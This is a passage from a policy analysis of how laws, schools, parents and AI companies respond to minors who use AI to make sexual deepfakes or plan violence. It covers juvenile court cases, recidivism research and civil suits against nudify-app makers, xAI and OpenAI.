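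The parental alert is the only step designed for a child who may hurt someone else. It doesn't seem to cover fake nudes, harassment without threats, or hacking, although a parent could do at least as much about those. It reaches only families who have linked their accounts, and a teenager who is planning harm can unlink his. Alerts can also fail to arrive. In tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen linked accounts, and no alert was sent to the parents' accounts. Chakarian (2026) also covers this failure in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*.

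Notifying parents also reduces teenagers' privacy. In a survey reported by Education Week (2023), 22% of students worried that data from school monitoring could reach the police. Just over 20% worried that it could help officials identify students seeking reproductive health care, and 18% worried that it could expose those seeking gender-affirming care. Teenagers with such worries may stop confiding in a chatbot or move to one with no safeguards. OpenAI tries to limit the harm by giving parents only the information they need to keep the teenager safe, without access to the conversations.

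But even a short alert can be dangerous if a parent is abusing the child. A 15-year-old who writes that he wants to kill his stepfather may be writing about a man who beats him. The automated system would be right to flag a threat against a real person, and a reviewer would be right to find that he broke the rules. An alert would then go to the home where the violence is happening, and perhaps to the stepfather himself.

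Human reviewers should look for signs of abuse before they notify anyone, and treat a threat against a parent differently from a threat against a classmate. If they find signs of abuse, it is better to notify a child protection agency than the family. An automatic alert would miss every case of abuse. Reviewers will still miss some, because children often hide it.

Telling the teenager first would also help in less urgent cases. If the company tells him it will contact his parents the next day, he has a chance to explain himself to them first, or to tell the company why it shouldn't contact them. Warning him would be a mistake if he had a weapon and a plan for that evening, because the police would need to know at once.

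In April 2026 OpenAI said that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact to be notified when the user may need support. A version for teenagers could let them name someone other than a parent, such as an aunt, a grandparent or a school counsellor. The contact would have to be an adult who had agreed to the role in advance. Otherwise, a boy who makes fake nudes with his friends could name one of them.

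## How criminal and juvenile law treat the child

If a police report about a child misuser leads to court, it is usually a juvenile court. These courts exist mainly to change a young person's behaviour, while adult courts also aim to punish. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General described juvenile justice as "designed to emphasize the rehabilitative needs of the offenders" when it announced the outcome of the Lancaster case.

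Juvenile court procedure reflects this aim. In Pennsylvania, a judge "adjudicates" a child delinquent rather than convicting them, and then orders a "disposition" instead of a sentence. Most American states have no juries in juvenile court. Before deciding on a disposition, the judge usually reads a report on the child's family, schooling and mental health. Dispositions include counselling, probation and a stay in a juvenile institution, and they normally end by early adulthood. Courts often seal or erase the record. The Lancaster boys can have theirs expunged after two years if they stay out of legal trouble, according to Scolforo.

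Juvenile hearings are normally closed to the public. The Lancaster hearing was open because the boys had admitted acts that would be felonies in an adult court, and more than 100 pupils and parents came. Officials declined to discuss two other Pennsylvania school cases because of confidentiality, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lancaster County teens who created AI nude images of classmates* (2026). Closed hearings keep employers from learning what a 25-year-old did at 14. They also prevent outsiders from counting the outcomes for pupils who make sexual deepfakes, so the known ones come from a handful of unusual cases.

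### How young is too young

| Place | Minimum age | What can happen to younger children |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 14 | Child protection services can require them to take courses |
| Japan | 14 | Child guidance centres can send serious cases to a family court |
| South Korea | 14 | A family court can order protective measures from age 10 |
| England and Wales | 10 | Social services may step in |
| Massachusetts | 12 | Child welfare services may step in |
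| Pennsylvania, Louisiana, Texas | 10 | Child welfare services may step in |
| North Carolina | 10 for most offences | Juvenile court from age 8 for some serious felonies |
| South Carolina | None | Not applicable |

The ages for the American states are those at which a juvenile court can find a child delinquent. A 13-year-old who shares a fake nude of a classmate can therefore face charges in Manchester or Philadelphia but not in Madrid or Seoul. The United Nations committee on children's rights recommends a minimum age of at least 14. South Korean politicians have debated lowering their country's minimum to 13, partly because of crimes by children below the current limit.

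The upper age limit for juvenile court also varies by state. Texas and Louisiana treat 17-year-olds as adults, so a 17-year-old there faces full adult penalties for a picture that would be a juvenile court matter in Pennsylvania. Many states also let judges transfer serious cases against younger teenagers to adult court.

Another authority may still act against a child who is too young to prosecute. In October 2025, Spain's data protection agency issued a formal warning to a 13-year-old who had shared a sexual deepfake of a girl. *¿Es posible sancionar penalmente en España la difusión de las deepfakes pornográficas?* (Sánchez Benítez, 2025) explains that the agency could do this because a person's face counts as personal data.

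### Laws with no child offender in mind

Laws on CSAM mostly define the crime by what the picture shows, regardless of the maker's age. US federal law covers a picture altered to show an identifiable child in sexually explicit conduct, and an adult who makes one to distribute faces up to 15 years in prison. English law has covered realistic fakes, which it calls "pseudo-photographs", since the 1990s, and making one carries a maximum sentence of ten years. Neither law exempts a child who makes a picture of another child.

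The Take It Down Act, which became federal law in May 2025, covers fake nudes that may not be explicit enough to count as CSAM. The Act criminalizes publishing a real or fake intimate image of a minor to humiliate or harass the minor, or to arouse anyone. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, compared with two when the person shown is an adult. The Act also criminalizes threatening to publish such an image, but not making one and keeping it.

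The Act has no exception for offenders under 18, but few of them are likely to face charges under it, so state law is the relevant law for most pupils. Federal prosecutors can generally take a juvenile to court only if they certify that the state can't or won't handle the case, or that the case involves certain serious crimes.

Forty-six states now have laws on deepfakes, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen (cited in Scolforo). At least half the states passed one in 2025 (Hollingsworth, 2026, *AP report*). The Stanford researchers asked some of the people behind such laws about child offenders. Several conceded that they hadn't really had children in mind as offenders and weren't sure what the right response was. One saw the incidents as cyberbullying, while another favoured criminal punishment because they saw the crime as adult in nature (Pfefferkorn).

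The researchers interviewed only four legislators and legislative aides. But Pfefferkorn also reports that the recent state laws on AI-made CSAM, with few exceptions, failed to account for children as offenders. The omission is surprising because some of the bills began with complaints from parents whose daughters appeared in fake nudes, and classmates often make such pictures. Another explanation may be that the bills met little opposition. One staffer said, "Nobody objects to trying to protect children", so perhaps nobody asked which children would be prosecuted.

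### What happened with sexting

American courts had already faced similar cases. In 2007, a Florida appeals court upheld a finding of delinquency against a 16-year-old girl for producing child pornography. She and her 17-year-old boyfriend had photographed themselves having sex and had shown the pictures to no one else. In 2017, Washington State's Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a 17-year-old boy who had sent a photo of his own genitals to an adult woman. As with deepfakes, legislators had written the statutes with adults who exploit children in mind.

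Prosecutions of teenagers for sexting were less common than the publicity suggested. *How Often Are Teens Arrested for Sexting?* (Wolak, Finkelhor and Mitchell, 2012) estimated that American police handled 3,477 cases of sexual images made by minors in 2008 and 2009. Police made an arrest in 18% of cases that involved only young people and no malice, 36% of cases in which a young person had acted maliciously or without consent, and 62% of cases that involved an adult. Many officers were therefore making distinctions that the statutes lacked, but this meant that how a teenager was treated depended on the officer handling the case.

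Over 20 states later passed separate sexting laws for minors. Florida made a first offence non-criminal in 2011, with eight hours of community service or a $60 fine. Washington reduced its penalties for minors in 2019. Since 2016, police in England have been able to record a sexting offence while noting that formal action would not be in the public interest, which makes the offence less likely to appear in later background checks.

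A child who accepts diversion under threat of a felony charge may be admitting to something that isn't a crime. In 2009, a Pennsylvania district attorney told pupils who appeared in semi-nude photographs that they could attend a course or face felony charges. The course included writing an essay on why their behaviour was wrong. Some families refused because they thought the girls had done nothing wrong, and a federal appeals court blocked the district attorney from prosecuting a girl for refusing.

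The comparison with sexting has limits, since the girl in a sexual deepfake never agreed to any picture. In Wolak and colleagues' terms, nearly all these cases would count as malicious or non-consensual. A law that excuses two 16-year-olds who exchange photos should not excuse a boy who undresses 20 classmates with an app. Legislators can still borrow smaller penalties and separate offences for minors from sexting laws, which would give prosecutors an option between a serious felony and no charge.

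### States that added counselling or education

A few states have special provisions for minors who break laws on sexual images. Massachusetts sends adolescents who break its 2024 law to an education programme on the law and the effects of sexting. The Markup reports that South Carolina's law on AI-made CSAM refers minors with no related record to family court and recommends counselling. Florida varies its penalties by motive and criminal history. Sharing intimate images to harass a victim is a misdemeanour the first time and a felony the second, while sharing them for profit is a felony even the first time. Florida's law spares many first offenders a felony record, but it doesn't provide counselling.

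Louisiana's law is the most recent and the most complicated. A 2023 statute on sexual deepfakes of minors allows a fine instead of prison, but anyone sent to prison must serve at least five years. The Markup described the statute as imposing a minimum of five years in jail, which leaves out the option of a fine. In 2024 the state added a lesser offence of sharing AI-made nudes to coerce, harass or intimidate, with a maximum penalty of six months' imprisonment, a $750 fine or both (Louisiana Legislature's *Act 142 (SB 6)* (2024)). After the middle school case, the governor signed a third law in June 2026, in force since 1 August, according to the bill tracker PRIA's *Louisiana HB 119* (2026).

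The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 119* (2026) is both harsher and more lenient than earlier law. It raises the maximum sentence for sharing an AI-made nude of somebody under 17 to five years, and makes possessing one a crime with the same maximum. But it places cases of offenders under 14 in the part of the Children's Code for families in need of services, which is separate from the part on delinquency. It does the same for offenders under 17 whom prosecutors charge under the state's sexting law, which now covers AI-made nudes.

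That sexting provision applies only if the young person meant to coerce, harass or intimidate somebody. The new possession offence requires no such intent and exempts only children under 14. Read literally, the law could send a 15-year-old who torments a girl with a fake nude to family services, while one who keeps a fake nude out of curiosity could face a delinquency case. Legislators can hardly have intended this. Prosecutors can avoid this result by choosing charges sensibly, but the separate rule for children was meant to reduce reliance on prosecutors' choices.

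The law also requires public schools to tell pupils in sixth grade and above about these crimes in the first five days of every school year, and parents must sign a form. This addresses ignorance of the law, though parents may pay little attention to a form that arrives with many others.

### What the courts did

Two of the best-documented cases began in autumn 2023, one in Almendralejo, Spain, and the other in Pennsylvania. The victims in Almendralejo were 20 girls aged 11 to 15. On 20 June 2024, 15 pupils accepted responsibility for 20 counts of distributing child pornography and 20 of degrading treatment, and the judge gave each a year of supervised probation. According to Sánchez Benítez, they had to take classes on sex and relationships, gender equality and the responsible use of technology. The court wiped their phones before returning them, but this did not remove any copies of the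 pictures on other people's phones.

Spanish juvenile law normally limits such orders to two years, so the pupils got half the usual maximum. The data protection agency later fined one of them €2,000, reduced to €1,200 because he admitted responsibility and paid voluntarily. Sánchez Benítez suspects this second penalty for the same act broke the rule against double punishment. He also thinks Spain doesn't need the new crime of distributing sexual deepfakes that a 2025 bill would create, since the court dealt with this case under existing law.

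The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that prosecutors in Lancaster initially charged each boy with 59 counts of sexual abuse of children and 59 of possessing child pornography. The boys admitted the 59 abuse counts, conspiracy and a misdemeanour. An adult would have faced up to ten years for a typical count, and a Pennsylvania juvenile court can order an initial placement of up to four years. The judge ordered six months of probation, 60 hours of community service, no contact with the victims and $12,000 in restitution for counselling. If each boy pays $12,000, each of the roughly 60 girls would receive about $400, enough for a few sessions with a therapist.

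The delay may have been a bigger failing than the leniency. The Spanish pupils had probably finished their year of probation by June 2025, nine months before the judge in Lancaster imposed any penalty. When the penalty came, the Lancaster boys were 16, and more than two years had passed since the tip to the school.

Prosecutors in the Lancaster case had to rely on older law. Pennsylvania passed a law in 2024 that defines explicit AI-made images of minors as CSAM, but it came into force after the boys had stopped making pictures in May. One defence lawyer said the case raised "very interesting, underlying legal issues", which another court would have to decide.

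Other Pennsylvania prosecutors chose much lighter charges. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a juvenile in Radnor was charged with harassment, and two in Council Rock were charged with unlawful dissemination of sexually explicit material by a minor. The facts may justify the difference, since few pupils make as many as 350 pictures, but the public cannot check because the proceedings are confidential.

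| Case | Charges | Maximum for an adult | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almendralejo, 15 pupils | 20 counts of distributing child pornography and 20 of degrading treatment | In the basic form, 5 years and 2 years per count | One year of supervised probation with classes |
| Lancaster, two boys | 59 counts of sexual abuse of children, conspiracy and a misdemeanour | Typically 10 years per abuse count | Six months of probation, 60 hours of service, $12,000 |
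| Louisiana, two boys | Ten counts each of unlawfully sharing AI-made images | Six months, $750 or both per count | None made public |
| Edmonton, two boys aged 14 | Making and possessing child sexual exploitation material, and voyeurism | 14 years for making it | Pending in June 2026 |
| Knightdale, North Carolina, one teenager | Several counts of sexual exploitation of a minor | Depends on the degree of the offence | Pending in July 2026 |
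| Parker County, Texas, a 16-year-old | Three felony allegations | 10 years for the basic offence of possessing such images | Pending in October 2026 |

In Louisiana, detectives charged the first boy under the 2024 law on 15 September 2025, according to the Lafourche Parish Sheriff's Office in *Sheriff Webre Provides Update on Sixth Ward Middle School Investigation* (2025). The ten counts match the number of people in the pictures, eight pupils and two adults. Hollingsworth and Brook (2025) reported for the Associated Press that a second boy faced identical charges that December. The authorities could have considered the law with the five-year prison terms and used the lesser one. This is some evidence against the prediction that prosecutors will bring no charge when the penalties are harsh, but only because the legislature had given them a lesser charge to bring.

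The Edmonton investigation moved faster. A teacher called the police in late March 2026 after pupils complained, and the charges were public by mid-June (Winnipeg Free Press, *Boys charged after exploitative images of girls at Edmonton school*, 2026). Someone had photographed several of the pupils without their consent, which may explain the voyeurism charge. Canadian law limits a youth sentence for these offences to two years, unless the prosecution persuades the court to impose an adult sentence.

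A North Carolina court issued a custody order for the Knightdale teenager on 18 June 2026, Littlehales (2026) reports in *Parents*. Such an order detains a young person while the case continues and isn't a sentence. One mother said the suspect had also manipulated her daughter's photo, but not in a way that led to a charge. In another case in the state, middle school boys face juvenile charges over fake nudes made from a softball photo (Focal News, *Union County Mothers Speak Out After AI-Generated Nude Images of Their Daughters*, 2026).

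The Texas case began when TikTok reported the material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, according to CBS News' *North Texas teen accused of possessing, uploading AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026). The teenager faces three felony allegations (WBAP's *Parker County Teen Accused Of Using AI To Create Nude Images*, 2026). *Parker County 16-year-old charged with using AI to create 'deep fake' nude* (Marocco, 2026) reports that the pictures allegedly show younger children. A 16-year-old who makes sexual pictures of much younger children may need a different kind of assessment from one who makes them of classmates.

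South Korea has by far the most known suspects in sexual deepfake cases. Its National Police Agency identified 682 in 2024, and 548 of them were teenagers. Of these, 104 were aged 10 to 13, too young to prosecute. Since that autumn, the maximum prison sentence has been seven years for making or distributing a sexual deepfake and three for possessing or watching one, with higher penalties when the picture shows a child. The police figures don't include the penalties courts imposed. Teenagers may also make up a smaller share of offenders than of suspects, because a classmate who knows the victim is easier to trace than a stranger on Telegram.

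### Does a court appearance prevent reoffending?

The best evidence on diversion comes from trials that decided more or less at random which young offenders went to court. *Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (2010), a review by Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg, pooled 29 such trials with 7,304 young people. Those who went through the courts did not offend less afterwards than those who were diverted, and on most measures they offended slightly more. The courts did worst when compared with diversion that included a service such as counselling.

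These trials mostly involved minor offences like theft, and some date from the 1970s. The more recent *Crossroads in juvenile justice* (Cauffman et al., 2021) followed 1,216 boys for five years after a first arrest for a moderately serious offence in California, Louisiana or Pennsylvania. It reports that the boys who went to court were more likely to be arrested again and less likely to finish school than similar boys whose cases officials handled informally. The researchers matched the boys statistically, but officials may have sent boys to court for reasons that weren't in the data.

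Juveniles who commit a sexual offence are seldom caught for another. Caldwell (2016), in *Quantifying the Decline in Juvenile Sexual Recidivism Rates*, combined 106 datasets covering 33,783 young people. About 5% had a new sexual offence on record after an average of five years, and in the studies since 2000 the figure was below 3%. They were much more likely to commit other kinds of offences.

The true rate for sexual deepfakes could be higher, because these rates count only young people who were caught reoffending, and victims often don't report sexual offences. Most of the young people had touched or assaulted someone, whereas a boy with a nudify app can repeat his offence in a minute without leaving his room. But even if the true rate were four times as high, 80% of these boys would not reoffend within five years.

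It is hard to justify putting a child on a sex offender register, possibly for decades. In *Effects of juvenile sex offender registration on adolescent well-being* (2018), Letourneau and colleagues compared 73 registered boys with 178 unregistered boys, all in treatment for harmful sexual behaviour. The registered boys were four times as likely to report a recent suicide attempt, and five times as likely to say that an adult had approached them for sex in the past year. Boys with more serious problems may be more likely to be registered, so registration may not have caused the whole difference.

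Registering juveniles as sex offenders doesn't seem to make anyone safer. In South Carolina, Letourneau and colleagues found no sign that it reduced sexual reoffending by juveniles or deterred others from a first offence. They also found that prosecutors became less willing to pursue charges against juveniles after the state began to register them. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court struck down lifetime registration for juveniles in 2014, partly because so few of them reoffend.

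There is less evidence for restorative justice in sexual cases. *Restorative Justice and Sexual Assault* (Daly, 2006) examined 385 cases of sexual offences by young people in South Australia. About half the cases that went to court ended without a proven sexual offence. Cases went to a conference, which the victim could attend, only if the young person admitted the offence, so those victims at least got an acknowledgement. Daly concluded that conferences may do victims less harm than court. But a young person who admits an offence early probably differs from one who denies it, and none of the cases involved deepfakes.

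The Lancaster case shows that even a guilty plea may not bring an acknowledgement. Neither boy apologised or accepted the judge's offers to speak. They may have felt no remorse, or their lawyers may have advised silence because parents were preparing civil claims. A meeting could also have made things worse. One girl said that one of the boys had shown "fake empathy" when girls confided in him, before they knew he had helped make the pictures. She could reasonably distrust an apology from him and refuse to meet him.

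### The case for prosecuting

The girls in Lancaster described anxiety attacks, trouble concentrating and a fear that the pictures would reappear years later. One said she had needed trauma therapy even to walk around her neighbourhood. Many people at the hearing called for the toughest sentence, according to 2 News' *AI Abuse Images Pennsylvania School* (2026). If a court treats such harm as a prank, it tells the victims that their suffering matters little and may discourage other girls from coming forward. Nadeem Bezar, a lawyer for some of the victims, welcomed the case because it showed that the legal system was not treating the pictures as "no big deal".

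Prosecution is also hard on victims. The Lancaster girls had to identify their own faces in pornographic pictures for detectives, and one told the judge that revisiting the experience again and again was excruciating. Some families will want a trial, while others will only want the pictures removed. Prosecutors should ask families early what they want, but the final decision can't rest on one victim's wishes alone when one boy has harmed 59 girls who may disagree.

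Prosecution also brings powers that schools and counsellors lack. Police can get a warrant to search a phone, trace who received a picture and find victims who don't know about it. A court can order the offender to stay away from the victims and punish him if he doesn't. These powers are useful even if the case ends in counselling, as the Almendralejo case partly did.

Deterrence is a weaker argument, because younger teenagers think less about distant penalties than adults do, some of whom have said that the threat of jail would have stopped them from abusing intimate images. It is more convincing for organised groups, whose members have time to learn the rules. In September 2026 the FBI announced the detention of a 17-year-old from Maine for sexual exploitation, threats and other crimes as part of 764, a violent extremist network. Kapko (2026) reports in *Jail time for Maine child in 764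 marks turning point* that this was the first federal case of its kind against a minor.

Officials have not disclosed any use of AI in the case, but it shows what could go wrong if the law never prosecuted children. Allison Nixon, a researcher who tracks these groups, told Kapko that members try to do as much harm as possible before they turn 18 and then recruit children to do their "dirty work". An adult who sells fake nudes could likewise pay a 15-year-old to make them. Nixon was reluctant to normalize imprisoning children, but argued that society needs protection from groups that exploit the difference in how the law treats children and adults.

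Repetition is another good reason to prosecute. The Lancaster boys kept making pictures for about six months after one of them accidentally shared an image with other pupils. If an adult had confronted them in November 2023 and they had continued, the case for a felony charge would be very strong. But the school didn't call the police, and no public information suggests that anyone clearly warned the boys, so their persistence is weaker evidence that a warning would have failed.

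Any threshold for prosecution requires someone to apply it, and their discretion can be unfair. Lindsay Hawthorne of Enough Abuse told The Markup that when charges depend on a prosecutor's choice, they are more likely to fall on young people of colour and LGBTQ+ youth. Diversion is also discretionary, and children whose families can afford a good lawyer are more likely to get it. Prosecutors could publish the criteria they use, such as the number of victims, threats, sales and whether the child continued after a warning. They could also publish yearly totals of how many children they charged and diverted. Neither step would require naming a child or opening a hearing to the public.

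## When companies, parents and schools are liable

Juvenile courts seldom make a child pay for much of the harm. The restitution in Lancaster came to a few hundred dollars for each girl, and a 13-year-old in Spain is too young to prosecute. Victims can sue for damages in civil court, where they only have to show that their account is more likely true than not. But few teenagers have much money, so victims also sue parents, schools and AI companies, who may have more and might have been able to prevent the harm.

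### Suing the child

American law has no general minimum age for civil liability, although some states exempt children under seven. Courts judge a careless child by what a reasonable child of that age would do, but a child who deliberately causes harm is liable much as an adult is. A boy who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate acts deliberately, so his age is little defence.

The girl can sue for invasion of privacy or emotional distress, but she has to prove how badly he harmed her. Under section 2255 of title 18 of the US Code, victims of certain child sexual offences can claim $150,000 without proving any loss. In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), a federal appeals court applied this section to altered photographs. A lawyer had turned innocent pictures of two girls into pornographic ones for use as court exhibits, and he had to pay $300,000.

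He was an adult, but the statute sets no lower sum for children. Thirteen girls are suing in Lancaster. If each won the minimum from each boy, each boy would owe $1.95 million. Bankruptcy generally doesn't cancel debts for wilful and malicious injury, so a boy whose probation lasted six months could still owe the money at 40. The girls would also gain little from a judgment he can't pay.

In February 2024, a New Jersey girl sued a classmate in federal court over a fake nude he allegedly made of her. She asked for $150,000 for each time he shared it. The suit seems to have produced no published judgment.

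The DEFIANCE Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give such claims a clearer legal basis. A 2022 federal law already allows suits over real intimate images, but it is doubtful whether it covers fakes. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, the person shown in a sexual deepfake could sue anyone who knowingly made it, shared it, asked for and received it, or kept it intending to share it. She would have to prove that the defendant knew she hadn't consented or recklessly disregarded whether she had. She could claim $150,000 ($250,000 if the deepfake was tied to sexual assault, stalking or harassment) or, instead, her actual losses and the defendant's profits. Courts could also add punitive damages, order deletion of the images and let her sue under a pseudonym. She would have ten years to sue from her 18th birthday or from when she discovered the image, whichever came later.

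The Senate passed the bill on 13 January 2026, but it has stalled in the House. The celebrity Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol on 17 November to press for a vote (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*). According to Fight for the Future's campaign page *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, supporters will have to start again if the House doesn't vote before it breaks in December.

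For a schoolgirl, the bill would add less than it seems, because section 2255 already lets her claim $150,000 if the picture is explicit enough to count as CSAM. The bill would help more with less explicit pictures and with adult victims, such as the two adults in the Louisiana pictures. It would also make a boy who asked a friend for a copy liable for the same sum as the boy who made the picture, which is hard to justify if he is 13.

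### What parents have to answer for

In most American states, parents are not automatically liable for everything their children do. Many states make them pay for some deliberate harm up to a cap, which in Pennsylvania is $1,000 for each injured person and $2,500 for each incident. Louisiana's Civil Code is much stricter. It makes parents responsible for damage done by a child who lives with them, even if they supervised the child carefully. In Spain, parents are liable alongside a young offender, though a judge can reduce their share if they weren't seriously at fault.

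Otherwise, the victim has to prove that the parents were negligent, meaning that they knew or should have known that their child needed controlling, could have done something about it and failed to. In *Boston v. Athearn* (2014), a 13-year-old boy had set up a fake Facebook page in a classmate's name, with a distorted photo of her. Georgia's appeals court held that his parents were not liable for failing to prevent this, because they had no reason to expect it. But the page stayed up for 11 months after the school told them about the boy's misconduct, and the court let the claim over those months go ahead.

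By this reasoning, parents take on most of their legal risk when someone first tells them what their child has done. The Lancaster families are also suing the boys' parents, and the outcome may depend largely on whether those parents heard about the tip in November 2023. Proving negligence can also make it easier to collect damages, since home insurance usually excludes deliberate harm but may cover a parent's carelessness.

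### What schools owe the victims

Some Lancaster parents began a lawsuit in 2024, according to FOX43's *Parents of alleged victims in AI porn scandal*. The current federal case began on 15 June 2026, according to Law360. On 23 November, 13 girls and 18 parents filed a new version of the complaint. It accuses the school of negligence, of negligently causing emotional distress and of violating Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education.

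To prove negligence, the families must show that the school owed the girls a duty and harmed them by breaking it. Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026) summarises their allegations. The school allegedly did little more to investigate than interview the accused boy, who denied everything. Staff did not interview other pupils or check any devices, and one administrator later told parents that "boys will be boys". The only police report came from a parent, on 29 May 2024.

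The school denies that it broke any duty. In July it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that law enforcement already had the tip because it came through Safe2Say, which the state attorney general's office runs. The school also says it sent that office its findings in December 2023, according to WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026). If so, the office that later prosecuted the boys knew about the allegation almost from the start. There is no reported ruling on these arguments.

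Even if the school had a duty to call the local police, a call in November 2023 could have prevented only the pictures made after it. The boys allegedly continued until at least May 2024, so the dates of the pictures could determine how much of the harm the school has to pay for.

A claim for failure to report is harder still, because staff can argue that the reporting law doesn't cover a classmate's fake nude. Many courts also hold that victims can't sue directly under a reporting law, although a breach may be evidence of negligence. Public schools often have immunity from negligence claims, but a private school like the one in Lancaster doesn't.

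Title IX applies to public and private schools that receive federal money. Under *Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education* (1999), a victim has to prove that the school knew of the harassment and responded with "deliberate indifference". A slow or clumsy response doesn't make the school liable unless it was clearly unreasonable. The harassment must also have been so severe, pervasive and offensive that it effectively denied the victim equal access to education.

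Education Law Report (2025) describes a claim that met this standard well enough that the court refused to dismiss it. An elementary school principal allegedly knew that a boy tended to assault girls and did nothing, and a girl had to ride the bus with him every day. The court noted that the district could have suspended him, put monitors on the bus or separated the two children. The Louisiana girl also had to share a bus with a boy she accused, but staff at her school had known about the pictures for only a few hours when the fight broke out.

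The Lancaster school's argument that law enforcement already had the tip is weaker against the Title IX claim, which concerns what the school itself did for the girls. But the families have to show that the school received federal money. Bot Mutiny reports that they cite internet subsidies and a pandemic loan programme. They may also recover little under Title IX. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), most courts have refused to award damages for emotional distress under it, and most of the harm to these girls was emotional distress. The families are more likely to be compensated for that through a negligence claim.

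### Suing the maker of the tool

The Lancaster families are also suing ten unnamed AI companies for negligence and under section 2255. They allege that the tools lacked adequate age checks and moderation, and want the court to order safeguards. Section 2255 may be harder to use against a company than against the boys, because the families would have to prove that the company itself broke one of the criminal laws the section covers.

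The New Jersey girl does know which app her classmate allegedly used. In October 2025 she sued the maker of ClothOff, alleging that it offered the app without the safeguards needed to prevent CSAM (Mealey's, *Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into 'Hyperrealistic' Porn*, 2025). Earlier lawsuits mostly targeted the people who made and shared such pictures, according to Indicator. ClothOff's owner is a company in the British Virgin Islands, and the two developers she is suing apparently live in Belarus, according to New Jersey 101.5. In her complaint, she also blames the app for the pictures of schoolgirls in Spain in September 2023.

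She wants the court to shut ClothOff down and make it delete all its images. TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight* describes the trouble her lawyers, who include a Yale Law School clinic, have had finding the defendants. If the defendants never appear, the court can rule without them, but an American judgment is hard to enforce in Minsk. An injunction could still be useful against hosting and payment companies, because anyone who knowingly helps a defendant disobey it can be in contempt of court.

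Mainstream AI companies are easier to find. In a proposed class action over Grok, the plaintiffs argue that the chatbot was a defective product and that xAI negligently failed to use standard safety measures (ABA Journal). To prove a design defect, they generally have to show that a reasonable, safer design was available. xAI blocked such edits within days of deciding to, which suggests that a safer design was available. American evidence rules generally prevent plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove a defect, but allow them to use it to prove that a safer design was feasible if the company denies this.

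That case is still at an early stage. A judge refused the company's request to pause it or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. One of the four plaintiffs says her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a minor, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. In another class action, Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm for the plaintiffs, says a perpetrator used an app based on xAI's technology to make sexual pictures of several girls. Huo (2026), in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, reports that more plaintiffs have joined and that Stability AI, which develops image models, is also a defendant.

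xAI has meanwhile sued a South Carolina man who allegedly made CSAM with Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that the company is facing suits that argue the opposite about who is responsible. If a company relies on its terms of use to shift the cost to users, this will work badly against a 14-year-old, who can usually back out of the contract.

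### Suits over violence

According to a claim filed in British Columbia, the Tumbler Ridge attacker was 17 during the conversations that OpenAI's staff reviewed and 18 at the time of the shooting (Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)). Other victims and their families sued OpenAI in San Francisco in April 2026 for negligence and product liability (Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026)). More suits had been filed by September (OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026)).

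On 7 December, OpenAI asked the federal courts to dismiss these cases. It argues that it has no duty to warn, unlike a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. In most of the United States, people have no general duty to stop someone else from committing a crime, and a therapist's duty is an exception based on the relationship with the patient. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The refusals are good evidence against the claim that ChatGPT helped plan the attack, but they help OpenAI less against the claim that it failed to warn, because each refusal was also a sign that something was wrong.

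OpenAI makes a similar argument in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the attacker planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). One victim's widow replies that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

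| Suit | Who allegedly did the harm | AI company | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey girl against a classmate | The classmate | None sued | No published judgment |
| New Jersey girl against ClothOff | A classmate | Based abroad and hard to find | No ruling reported |
| Lancaster families | Two pupils | Not yet identified | New complaint, 23 November 2026 |
| Grok class action in San José | X users and one plaintiff's father | xAI | Judge refused to pause or move it |
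| Tumbler Ridge, US suits | An attacker aged 17 when the chats took place and 18 at the shooting | OpenAI | Request to dismiss, 7 December 2026 |

No court seems to have decided yet whether an AI company is liable for what a minor did to someone else. In May 2025, a judge let a mother's claims against Character.AI and Google go ahead (Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025)), but that case was about the death of her son, who had used the chatbot. Nobody has yet taken an AI company to court over the school cases, where the alleged wrongdoers are clearly minors.

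### Platform immunity and European rules

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. It will usually protect Snapchat from a suit over a fake nude that a pupil posted there. It probably protects the maker of a nudify app much less, because the app produced the picture. The maker could reply that the pupil supplied both the photo and the instruction, and higher courts have not settled the question. Grok's maker has a weaker defense because Grok both made the pictures and posted them.

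A law that bans the function itself avoids some of the argument over whether a product is defective. xAI is challenging Minnesota's ban on nudification with support from the Trump administration's Justice Department, but a federal judge refused to block the law in September 2026 (Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026)). Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) expresses little sympathy for nudify apps but argues that the law covers much more than those apps.

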